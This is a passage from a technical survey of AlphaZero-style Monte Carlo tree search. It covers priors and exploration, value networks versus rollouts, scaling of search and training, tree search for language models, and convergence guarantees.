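Noise is added only at the root, so if the point of a move is a surprising follow-up two turns later, the search has to find that follow-up with the unchanged priors. Leela's training settings have the same limit. Unvisited root moves start at the value of a certain win, so in practice the search tries each at least once, but deeper in the tree unvisited moves start 0.26 below the average. A single visit also gives only one value estimate, and a sacrifice that pays off six moves later usually looks like a plain loss of material.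 Czech and colleagues suggest another remedy, ε-greedy search, in which a small share of selections ignores the usual selection rule and explores.

Missing a good move in self-play also affects later games, because training fits the next policy network to the visit counts, and a move without visits gets a target of zero. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes how this training can also help, because the network learns to spread its priors when the search spreads its visits over several moves.

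### Plaskett's puzzle

A chess study by the composer Gijs van Breukelen is a well-known test of how a search copes with surprising moves. In 1987 the grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels, and only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White is far behind in material but can force checkmate in 15 moves. The solution starts with a knight check and, two moves later, needs a quiet-looking bishop check that gives up the knight.

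Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave a corrected version of the puzzle to Leela and Stockfish 14. Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate. Of these, 92.5 per cent came after a wrong first move, a knight capture with a prior of 15.8 per cent. The winning check had a prior of 7.4 per cent and received the same share of the search. Leela estimated White's chance of winning after it at 4.9 per cent. Stockfish found the mate after searching 1.9 billion positions in 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. After adjusting for the engines' different speeds on tournament hardware, the researchers calculated that Leela had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish.

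If the two moves had looked equally good, their priors would have given the capture about twice as many visits as the check. It received 12.5 times as many, so most of the imbalance came from the values. Maharaj and colleagues also point out that the sacrifice shows no benefit until the search has covered the whole mating sequence.

Leela's main difficulty was further down the tree, in a line where White has to find several unlikely moves one after another, rather than a lack of visits to the first move. When the researchers played the knight check for Leela, it found the mate after 5.5 million more positions. It had already searched about 4.4 million positions behind that move in the original search. If the move had kept the same share of the search, about 75 million positions in total might have been enough.

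Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with a newer Leela network, so it is unclear whether current versions solve the puzzle. But the networks have become better at guessing tactical moves. In a test by the Leela project (Lc0, 2024), larger policy networks solved a steadily larger share of chess puzzles without search.

The evidence is better for cases where only one prior is wrong. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles that a Leela network gets wrong without search, although one of its intermediate layers favours the right move. They chose only puzzles in which the network gives each of the player's later moves a probability above one half, so only the first move's prior is wrong. They ran Leela twice on each puzzle, once with its normal priors and once with priors taken from the second-to-last layer of the same network. The value estimates were the same in both runs,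 so the difference in results comes from the priors alone.

| Search budget (positions) | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with the normal priors | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Solved with the second-to-last layer's priors | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The misleading priors did a lot of harm in very short searches and almost none after 2,048 positions. This fits the waiting-time formula, since the median prior of the right move was 16 per cent, so the wait should be a few dozen simulations at most. Most of the puzzles that remained difficult were difficult for a different reason. With the self-play settings, the search failed to rank the right move first in 49 of them, and in most of those the value network evaluated the position after the right move as lost.

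## How the value network replaces rollouts

Where plain MCTS plays a rollout from the leaf, AlphaZero uses the value network's output, between −1 and +1, as the simulation's result. It uses a real result only when the simulation reaches a finished game. DeepMind developed this design gradually between 2015 and 2017, and for most of that time its Go programs used a value network and rollouts together.

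### AlphaGo's mixed evaluation

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui gave a leaf *s* the value

$$V(s) = (1-\lambda)\,v(s) + \lambda z$$

where *v*(*s*) is the output of the value network, *z* is the result of a rollout from the leaf, and λ sets the balance. Silver and colleagues chose λ = 0.5, which gives the two equal weight.

AlphaGo's rollouts had to be fast, so they used a simple policy based on small patterns of stones. It picked a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, but it was much weaker, predicting human experts' moves 24 per cent of the time compared with the network's 57 per cent. AlphaGo ran a new rollout on every visit to a leaf but evaluated the leaf with the value network only once, since a repeat would have returned nearly the same number. It also waited until about 40 simulations had gone through a move before adding the resulting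 position to the tree. A leaf could therefore collect dozens of rollouts but only one network value, and the program averaged rollout results and network values separately before combining them.

Silver and colleagues compared the value network with rollouts on positions from human expert games. They predicted each game's outcome from either one pass of the network or the average of 100 rollouts, and measured the squared error. The network was consistently more accurate than the fast rollouts. It also came close to the accuracy of rollouts in which AlphaGo's strongest policy network chose every move, with 15,000 times less computation. That is about the ratio one would expect, since 100 rollouts of 150 moves each need 15,000 network evaluations. At 3 milliseconds each, evaluating one leaf this way would take 45 seconds if the evaluations ran one after another. Because the test measured error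 against the results of human games, it does not show how close either method came to the minimax value.

The value network's advantage was less clear in actual play. Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with about five seconds per move, and rated them on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points corresponds to winning about 79 per cent of games. AlphaGo scored 2,890 with both evaluations, 2,416 with rollouts alone and 2,177 with the value network alone. The version with only the value network still rated above every earlier Go program, but it lost 61 per cent of its games against the rollout-only version. Hardware may explain some of this, because the rollout-only version could use all eight graphics processors for its policy network, while the other had to give six of them to the value network.

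The version of AlphaGo that averaged the value network's estimate with the rollout result won at least 95 per cent of its games against the versions that used only one of them. Silver and colleagues concluded that the two evaluations complement each other, because the value network approximates the results of strong play and a rollout gives the exact score of a game between weak players. Averaging two estimates also reduces the error by about 30 per cent if their errors are unrelated and about equal in size.

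### Overfitting in the first value network

When Silver and colleagues trained a value network in the obvious way, to predict the winner from every position in complete games, it memorised the games. They used human games from the KGS server, and the network's mean squared error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones.

The data set contained 29.4 million positions from only 160,000 games, so about 180 positions shared each result. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone, so a network that recognises the game can predict the winner without evaluating the position.

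The remedy was to take one position from each of 30 million new games. In each game, the program first played a random number of moves with the policy network trained on human games, then made one legal move completely at random, and then let its strongest policy network play both sides to the end. Only the position right after the random move went into the data set. The network trained on this data had an error of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data.

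AlphaGo Zero did not need this remedy. Its policy and value outputs share one network, and learning to predict moves limits how much that network can memorise results. When Silver and colleagues trained the shared network on KGS games with a weight of only 0.01 on the value error, that error was 0.177 on the training games and 0.185 on new ones.

### Dropping the rollouts

While the rollouts stayed weak, the games behind the value network became stronger with each version.

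| Program | Games the value network learned from | Leaf evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui (October 2015) | The policy network against itself, without search | Value network and rollouts |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol (March 2016) | Fast games by AlphaGo against itself | Value network and rollouts |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Self-play with search, after a start on human games | Value network and rollouts |
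| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Self-play with 1,600 simulations per move | Value network |
| AlphaZero (December 2017) | Self-play with 800 simulations per move | Value network |

AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, used the same network design and training method as AlphaGo Zero but kept rollouts. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, which shows that a program can play at the highest level without rollouts. The match doesn't establish that removing them helped, because Master also used handmade input features and started its training on human games.

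Removing the rollouts also made the search simpler. AlphaGo had to keep separate statistics for the rollouts and the value network, and to wait before extending the tree. AlphaGo Zero adds each leaf to the tree immediately and evaluates it with a single pass of the network, which supplies both the value and the priors for the next moves.

### What the value network predicts

A value network learns from results, so its output moves towards the average result of the games that pass through a position. If both players follow a policy *p*, this average is

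$$v^p(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,z \mid \text{play continues from } s \text{ with } p\,]$$

This average equals the minimax value only if the program never makes a mistake that changes the result.

To vary its self-play games, AlphaZero chooses moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, so it sometimes plays a losing move when it has found a winning one. Suppose a player can force a win only by finding the single right move five times in a row, and any other move loses. If each right move gets 90 per cent of the visits, the player wins 59 per cent of the games. The average result is +0.18, although the minimax value is +1. In a match AlphaZero always plays the most visited move, so it would not make these random mistakes, but its network, trained on self-play results, would still give the position about +0.18.

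An average is also harder to interpret than a minimax value. AlphaGo Zero predicts the probability of winning, because its games have no draws. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues replaced this with the expected result, scoring a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A value of +0.4 can then mean 70 per cent wins and 30 per cent losses, or 40 per cent wins and 60 per cent draws. However, the average can help choose between moves that all draw with perfect play. Their minimax values are equal, but the average is higher for a move after which opponents like AlphaZero itself more often go wrong.

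The average is also difficult to learn, because each game provides a single result. If one side wins from an even position, the network's target for that position is +1 or −1, although its value is 0. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to problems with continuous actions, describes this target as unbiased but high in variance. It instead trains the network on the search's estimate at the root, adjusted for exploratory visits. That estimate varies less from game to game, but it includes the network's existing errors.

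Another approach still trains the value network on game results but collects more of them. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) introduces Go-Exploit, which starts self-play games from positions throughout the game tree so that the games end sooner. Go-Exploit finished more than 323 games per training step in Connect Four, compared with AlphaZero's 147, and more than 147 in 9×9 Go, compared with AlphaZero's 75. Its value predictions had smaller errors than AlphaZero's, and the paper suggests the larger number of independent results as one possible reason.

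In *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers compared several such targets. Their own target follows the best moves found by the search, so exploratory moves do not lower the estimate. In a small problem where a table could store every value, training found the best policy with this target but not with AlphaZero's.

### Noise and bias

Rollouts and value networks have different kinds of error. Suppose rollouts from an even position win half the time. Each result is +1 or −1, so the standard deviation is 1, and the average of *n* rollouts has a standard error of 1/√*n*, which is 0.05 for 400 rollouts. Quadrupling the number of rollouts halves the standard error.

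Suppose a value network gives +0.4 to every position the search has reached in a branch that is lost for the player. The branch's average is then +0.4 whether the search has run one simulation there or 40,000. The search statistics don't reveal the mistake, because the evaluations all agree. The estimate improves only when the tree reaches positions that the network scores as lost, or the end of the game.

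The table gives the typical error of an average in four cases.

| Evaluations averaged | 1 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that are right on average | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Rollouts that are 0.2 too high on average | 1.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Value network that is always 0.1 too high | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Value network that scores a lost branch at +0.4 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

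One evaluation by a network that is off by 0.1 is as accurate as the average of 100 unbiased rollouts. With 800 simulations spread over a tree, few positions get 100 visits, so a fairly accurate network is a much better choice than rollouts. The last row shows the network's disadvantage.

The old evaluations stay in the average even after the search has found the loss. Suppose the best alternative is worth +0.1. Ignoring the exploration bonus, the search will prefer the losing move until that move's average drops below +0.1. If the search finds the refutation after 400 visits and every later visit returns −1, it needs about 110 more visits to switch to the alternative. If it finds the refutation after 40,000 visits, it needs about 11,000 more.

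Go has an example in the ladder, a capturing sequence of forced moves that can run across the whole board. Its result often depends on a stone far from where it starts. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. A network that misjudges a ladder is likely to misjudge all the positions along it, and the search has to follow the sequence nearly to the end to detect the error. Leela made the same kind of error in Plaskett's puzzle, where it still rated the winning check as losing after searching millions of the positions that follow it.

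In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues argue that MCTS suits neural networks because averaging over many positions tends to cancel the networks' errors, whereas alpha-beta search passes the largest errors up to the root. This is right when the errors are independent. If 400 leaves each have an error of about 0.4, their average is then off by only about 0.02. But positions in the same branch share most of their stones or pieces, so an error in evaluating a shared feature will affect all of them and will not cancel.

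AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero partly corrected for network errors by randomly rotating or reflecting the board before each evaluation, which averages out errors that depend on orientation. AlphaZero dropped this technique because the rules of chess and shogi lack Go's symmetries.

### The bias in rollouts

Rollouts are biased too, as in Fu's tic-tac-toe trap, because they measure how weak players would finish the game. Huang and Müller's *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* lists several well-known weaknesses of Go programs based on rollouts. In the "two safe groups" problem, a player wins if two groups of stones both survive, and each is safe if the player answers every attack correctly. If random play saves each group 80 per cent of the time, both survive in only 64 per cent of rollouts, so the average result is +0.28 even though the position is won. Another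 weakness is seki, where opposing groups share liberties and neither player can attack without losing stones, but a rollout policy that does not detect seki plays there anyway.

Programmers could try to reduce this bias by putting more Go knowledge into the rollouts. James, Konidaris and Rosman wrote in *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the effect of doing so was still poorly understood. A better rollout policy is also usually slower, and even rollouts by AlphaGo's strongest policy network would measure the results of that network's play, including its mistakes.

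Baier and Winands note in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids* that rollouts, by playing a game to the end, can detect long-term consequences that a programmer would otherwise have to describe by hand. A value network learns to estimate those consequences from finished games, which removes most of the need for rollouts during the search. Training can also reduce the network's bias, whereas a rollout policy's bias stays the same however many games the program plays.

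### A simpler way to learn values

There are other ways to train a value network than AlphaZero's combination of search and game results, and for small games they may be more accurate. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) tested a method that uses no tree search in training and has no policy network.

1. The program plays against itself. At each position it evaluates every position one move ahead and plays the best move, except that 30 per cent of the time it plays a random one.
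2. It records a target for each position, which is the value of the best move according to the current network.
3. It trains the network on these targets and starts again with the improved network.

Without a discount, the target is

$$y(s) = \max_a\,\left[R(s,a) - V(s_a)\right]$$

where *s*<sub>*a*</sub> is the position after move *a* and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the result if that move ends the game, and zero otherwise. The minus sign is there because the network scores each position for the player to move, who is now the opponent. If a program could apply this formula to every position in a game, and store the values in a table, it would have all the minimax values after at most as many rounds as the longest game has moves. This exact procedure is called value iteration, and the version with a network is approximate value iteration (AVI).

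AVI therefore estimates the minimax value, while AlphaZero's network estimates the average result of its own games. A random move in AVI's self-play affects which positions the program visits, but not the training target, because the target always uses the best move. In AlphaZero, a random move that loses the game changes the target for every earlier position.

There was reason to expect AVI to fail, because it trains a network on the network's own estimates, using moves that differ from those the program considers best. This combination, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the "deadly triad", can make the values grow without limit. Boige and colleagues trained AVI 20 times on each of their two main games, and the values never diverged. They suggest that the alternation between players may help. When the program takes a maximum over noisy values, it tends to pick one that is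 too high, but an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the opponent one move earlier, so the errors may partly cancel. They did not test this hypothesis.

The two main games were Connect Four and Hex on a 7×7 board, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. An oracle exists for both games, so Boige and colleagues could measure the distance from the minimax value directly. They gave AVI and AlphaZero the same network body, number of training positions and number of updates, and trained AlphaZero with search budgets from 32 to 512 simulations per move. They also tuned each method's main exploration setting.

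AVI's values were more accurate than AlphaZero's in both games. A larger search budget improved AlphaZero's values, but they remained less accurate even with 512 simulations. Boige and colleagues then had the two programs play each other, with AVI looking only one move ahead and AlphaZero using its full search.

| | Connect Four | Hex (7×7) |
|---|---|---|
| AVI's average score, from −1 to +1 | −0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.09 |
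| AVI's network evaluations per move | at most 7 | at most 49 |
| AlphaZero's network evaluations per move | 512 | 512 |
| AVI's training time | about 2 hours | about 20 hours |
| AlphaZero's training time with 512 simulations | about 2 days | about 4 days |

AVI was slightly weaker than AlphaZero in Connect Four and clearly stronger in Hex. Hex has no draws, so a score of 0.38 means AVI won 69 per cent of the games. The training times are only a rough guide because the runs used different machines.

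Part of AlphaZero's larger value error comes from its training target. Its network learns to predict the average result of imperfect play, which will differ from the oracle's minimax value even when the prediction is correct. This difference need not affect which moves the program chooses, so Boige and colleagues also tested whether AVI's more accurate values improve play. They replaced AlphaZero's values with AVI's and kept its search, policy network and number of simulations the same. The program then made fewer errors, as judged by the oracle, at every search budget in both games. AVI's values also did better in a plain minimax search with no policy network.

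The study does not show how much of the gain comes from the target alone, because AVI and AlphaZero also choose their training moves differently and so learn from different positions. The gain also depends on the game. In artificial games with two moves per position and a depth of 20, AVI's values were again more accurate, but its advantage in choosing moves was smaller. A tree search can look far ahead in such a narrow tree and make up for inaccurate leaf values.

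Boige and colleagues also tested AVI on Othello and 9×9 Go, which are too large for an oracle. They compared it with MiniZero, a separate implementation of AlphaZero, at 200 simulations per move. AVI kept improving during training but remained weaker, because it looks only one move ahead and spends the same effort on every legal move instead of searching deeper into the promising ones. MiniZero became stronger in both games when its search used AVI's values, still at 200 simulations per move.

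They did not test chess or full-sized Go, and their results for Othello and 9×9 Go measure strength against one fixed opponent, not distance from perfect play. They also warn that AVI's random exploration could miss strategies that depend on a rare sequence of moves. They still see a role for search, but think it may matter more for choosing moves during a game than for learning accurate values. They propose a program that learns its values as AVI does and keeps a policy network to guide the search.

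## What the networks gain in playing strength and computing cost

Running a neural network is slow. In the 1,000-game match that Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018, AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 60 million. AlphaZero still won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, and AlphaZero ran on 44 cores and four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. AlphaZero scored 57 per cent of the points, a lead of about 50 Elo. Strong chess programs draw most of their games against each other, so even a clearly better program gains only a small Elo lead.

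Silver and colleagues also gave AlphaZero less thinking time than Stockfish. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, when it examined one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. According to the news report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time. One AlphaZero position was therefore worth somewhere between 10,000 and 30,000 Stockfish positions. In shogi, AlphaZero won 46 per cent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

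These ratios compare whole programs on different hardware, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the networks alone. They also leave out the computation used for training. AlphaZero generated its self-play games on 5,000 TPUs, running for 9 hours in chess (45,000 TPU-hours) and 13 days in Go (about 1.6 million TPU-hours).

### Playing without search

Silver and colleagues measured the effect of search in AlphaGo Zero by entering the program in a tournament twice, once with search and once as a bare network that always played the move with the highest prior probability. The programs that searched had five seconds per move.

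| Program | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, bare network | Not stated | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong as the program that had beaten a professional 5–0 two years earlier. Search added 2,130 Elo points. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. At that speed it would have run about 20,000 in five seconds, so each doubling of the search added roughly 150 points on average. The tournament network was larger than the one timed in training, so the true number of simulations was probably lower.

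The bare network's rating also owes something to search, because its priors come from training on the visit counts of earlier searches.

A better network makes the same search stronger. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games and paired each with AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds per move. Switching from the older design to a residual network, whose layers add corrections to what earlier layers computed, gained more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one gained about 600 more.

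### How strength grows with the search budget

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, discussed in the section on the policy network, Bertil Braun measured the effect of search in chess over a wide range of search budgets. Braun trained a network of 6.3 million parameters for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics processors, which cost $43 to rent. The network played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which could examine a fixed number of positions per move. The ratings come from a published calibration of Stockfish at each limit, so they are not comparable with human ratings or the Go ratings above.

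| Simulations per move | Elo rating | Gain | Stockfish positions per move | Score against Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (highest prior) | 1,658 | – | 1,000 | 44% |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 10,000 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 50,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 100,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 200,000 | 53% |

The first hundred simulations added more playing strength than all the later ones combined. The last tenfold increase in simulations added 137 points, or about 41 per doubling. In a separate test between 200 and 1,600 simulations, the trend was about 81 points per doubling.

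The network's advantage over Stockfish also shrank with more simulations. With 100 simulations, the program played about evenly with a Stockfish that examined 100 times as many positions, but with 100,000 it did so only against one that examined twice as many.

Part of this decline comes from running more simulations in parallel in the deeper searches. A graphics processor is efficient only when it evaluates many positions at once, so a program searching for a single move has to start several simulations before the earlier ones have returned. Each then selects moves without the others' results. Braun's program ran 4 simulations at a time in the 10,000-simulation matches and 16 at a time in the 100,000-simulation matches. At 1,000 simulations per move, running 16 at a time made the matches about 11 times faster and lowered the program's strength by an estimated 45 points, which is within the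 margin of error. At 100 simulations per move, the loss was about 235 points.

Smaller networks also save time, but less than their size suggests. Braun trained a network with one-thirteenth as many parameters to imitate a larger one. With 64 simulations each, the small network was 291 points weaker. Given the time the large network took for 64 simulations, the small one could run only 186, because handling the tree and moving data take time whatever the network's size, and it was still 166 points weaker. It needed 850 simulations, which took far longer, to match the large network.

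How much search helps also depends on the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one MuZero network for Go and another for the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and tested each with searches of several lengths. Longer searches improved play in both games, but much more in Go, where the gain persisted throughout training. The fully trained MuZero's Go play kept improving as searches lengthened to ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than the searches used in training.

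Across 57 Atari games, by contrast, scores improved only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at about 100. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that MuZero's learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. If so, a longer search would add less reliable predictions. The Atari networks also played well with a single simulation, when the program follows its policy network. They had apparently already learned most of what a short search could add.

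### Exchanging training for search

If training can teach a network what a search would find, a program that trains longer can search less. Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, training about 200 AlphaZero networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saving 2,800 versions of them during training. Jones rated these versions by playing them against each other. The top of the rating scale was zero, the rating assigned to MoHex, a program that plays these boards perfectly.

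Between random and perfect play, a tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo. A program with twice its opponent's training computation therefore wins about two games in three. Jones compares this to a lottery in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two times in three.

On the 9×9 board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 simulations per move. With ten times as much training, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. At this rate, a program that needs 512 simulations could manage with about 34 after ten times the training, and with no search at all after about 200 times.

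Training costs money once, while search costs money on every move. Ten times as much training adds nine times the original training cost and cuts the search cost by 14/15, so it saves money overall once the original program would have spent about ten times its training cost on search. If the same rate held for chess, a single AlphaZero machine with four TPUs would have to search for about 12 years to reach that point. A program used by millions of people would reach it much sooner.

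Jones's rule comes from boards small enough for AlphaZero to reach perfect play. On 9×9, this took under three hours on one graphics processor. The training needed grew about sevenfold with each step in board size. If that continued, a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times as much training as 9×9, or most of a year on the same processor. Neumann and Gros also found that strength grows with the logarithm of training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024).

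Other evidence suggests that better training can replace search. In 7×7 Hex, Boige and colleagues' one-step value iteration beat an AlphaZero that ran 512 simulations per move. But training has diminishing returns too. Near the end of Braun's project, nine more hours of training raised the rating at 64 simulations by about 3 points. Braun expects larger gains to require a larger network, deeper searches in self-play or more varied training data.

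Jones could measure the distance to perfect play in Hex, but nobody has a perfect player to compare against in full-sized chess or Go. A rating of 5,185 therefore only reflects results against the other programs in the tournament. Elo also assumes that a program's results against some opponents predict its results against others. That assumption failed badly when much weaker opponents learned to beat the superhuman Go program KataGo.

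### Stockfish with a network of its own

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero's results cast doubt on the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. The match with Stockfish could not settle this, because the two programs differed in both search and evaluation.

Since version 12, released in September 2020, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network but kept its alpha-beta search. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program updates the previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

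Leela, which uses AlphaZero's kind of search, beat Stockfish in a final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019. Stockfish then won every final from mid-2020 to the end of 2024, most of them against Leela. It won the first of these shortly before it adopted its neural network, so the network cannot explain every win. But the later wins show that a program can benefit from a learned evaluation without using MCTS.

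The Stockfish 13 in Braun's matches had such a network, which is one reason Braun's figures look so much less favourable than AlphaZero's in 2018. Braun's program also had far less training, and at its best it was about 400 points below the top of the Stockfish 13 calibration.

### Tree search for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so one can treat a solution to a maths problem as a path through a tree. The model's probabilities serve as priors, and a value model estimates whether a partial solution will end in a correct answer.

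The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes two ways of using tree search with language models. Some systems search while answering a question and leave the model unchanged. Others search for good solutions and then train the model on them, as AlphaZero does with its self-play games.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to build such a training loop while developing its reasoning model R1, but gave up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team divided answers into steps, searched over them using a value model it had already trained, and then used the resulting solutions to retrain both the language model and the value model. Search improved the answers, but repeating the loop did not reliably improve the model.

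The report gives two reasons. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and even with a limit on the continuations at each step, the model tended to get stuck in local optima, settling on solutions that were better than their close alternatives but not the best available. It is also hard to train a value model to judge individual steps.

According to an appendix to the same report, long reasoning makes values difficult to learn because the model gets a reward only for the final answer and often corrects its mistakes on the way there. A wrong early step is therefore a weak predictor of the result, whereas in chess a player cannot take back a losing move.

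DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, a method that needs no value model. It samples several answers to the same question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. In a comparison on maths problems, PPO, an older method that uses a value model, did considerably worse with its usual settings than GRPO. PPO nearly caught up when the team changed one setting so that each step's training signal was the final reward minus the value model's estimate at that step, with no estimates from later steps.

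A system can also return to rollouts instead of using a value model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a search that completes each partial solution several times and uses the share of correct answers as its value. This requires a way to check answers, and each evaluation requires generating several complete solutions.

Later work suggests that the selection rule causes some of the trouble. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested an AlphaZero-style search with Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023. Each move in the tree was a line of text. The problems were school maths questions (GSM8K) and puzzles in which the player must make 24 from four numbers (Game24).

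| Correct answers | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero-style search | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, new selection rule | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game24, AlphaZero-style search | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game24, new selection rule | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

With the AlphaZero-style search, accuracy fell at the largest budget on both sets. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the wrong answers and found that the search had made too many visits to a few continuations and too few to the rest. Their new rule gives the leading candidates at the root equal numbers of simulations, drops the worse half and repeats until one is left. With this rule and the same language model and value network, accuracy rose with every increase in budget.

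The gains were small on GSM8K, where the large budget used more than twice as many tokens as the medium one and scored half a point higher. Tree search was much more useful on Game24. Without it, the model solved 54 per cent of the puzzles when it wrote 32 solutions and the value network picked the best.

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) identifies a different problem with visit counts. Two branches of a language tree can express the same idea in different words, but the search counts their visits separately, so it may explore one idea many times as if each version were new. The paper replaces these counts with learned counts that related steps share, which improved results over strong MCTS baselines on maths problems with tools and on search tasks. According to the paper, training with tree search can still bring only modest gains over methods like GRPO.

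*DeepSearch* (2025) built MCTS into the training of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95 per cent on a set of maths benchmarks, a record for its size at the time, and its training took 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours. AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, also searches over reasoning steps. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so its search has an exact simulator, as AlphaZero's does in chess.

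## Which guarantees survive when the networks are fixed

A common claim is that AlphaZero loses UCT's guarantee of finding the best move because it relies on neural networks. Maggiolo, Nuti and colleagues make this claim in *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity* (2025), where they used AlphaZero to build portfolios that offset the risk of a complex asset. They argue that the networks' estimates may be inaccurate and that training may settle on poor networks. They still used AlphaZero's answers as the reference wherever an exact calculation was infeasible.

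Training can produce bad networks. Once it ends, the networks are fixed, and the question is whether a search that uses them will still find the best move if it runs long enough. For a finite game with exact rules, a short argument shows that it will, however bad the networks are. AlphaZero therefore keeps the guarantee of convergence but gives up any proven speed of convergence. Some of its successors give up both.

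### Why the search still converges

The argument assumes that the game is finite, the program has the game's exact rules, every legal move has a prior above zero, and the networks do not change during the search.

It starts with the condition that the search never stops trying any move. Take a move *a* with prior *P*<sub>*a*</sub> and *n*<sub>*a*</sub> visits. PUCT prefers another move *b* only if *b*'s score is at least as high. When results run from 0 to 1, two averages differ by at most 1, so this requires

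$$\frac{P_b}{1+n_b} \ge \frac{P_a}{1+n_a} - \frac{1}{c\sqrt{N}}$$

The last term vanishes as *N* grows. If the search never returned to *a*, *b* would therefore get no more visits after about (1 + *n*<sub>*a*</sub>)*P*<sub>*b*</sub>/*P*<sub>*a*</sub>. If *a* has a prior of 0.01 and no visits, and *b* has a prior of 0.9, the limit is about 90. Every other move would have such a limit, but their total visits must keep growing, which is a contradiction. The search must therefore return to *a*, however badly the networks rate it.

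Maggiolo and colleagues write AlphaZero's formula with √(ln *N*) instead of the original √*N*. The argument works for both, because both grow without limit.

Leaf errors also lose their influence as the search grows, as they do in UCT. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes AlphaZero's search as adding a position to the tree the first time it reaches it. Each position therefore supplies only one network estimate, and all other simulations end in finished games. In the full game tree of tic-tac-toe, 294,778 of the 549,946 positions are unfinished, so after 10 million simulations at most 3 per cent of the results can be network estimates. Even if every estimate were wrong by the full distance between a win and a loss, the average at the root would shift by at most 3 per cent of that distance.

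The rest of the argument works upwards from the end of the game, as it does for UCT. Once the averages of the moves at a position have settled near their minimax values, a move that trails the best one by Δ gets only about *cP*√*N*/Δ visits, a vanishing share. The position's average then converges to the value of the best move, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) notes for MCTS in general. The same holds at each position above, up to the root, where the most visited move must eventually be a best one. The argument also holds when several moves tie for best, because it does not matter how the search divides its visits between them.

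The exploration bonus does not need to match the speed at which the averages settle, so the drifting rewards that invalidated the 2006 proof of UCT's rate are not a problem here. Chance moves, like those in Maggiolo and colleagues' financial markets, are not a problem either, because with enough visits the frequency of each outcome approaches its true probability.

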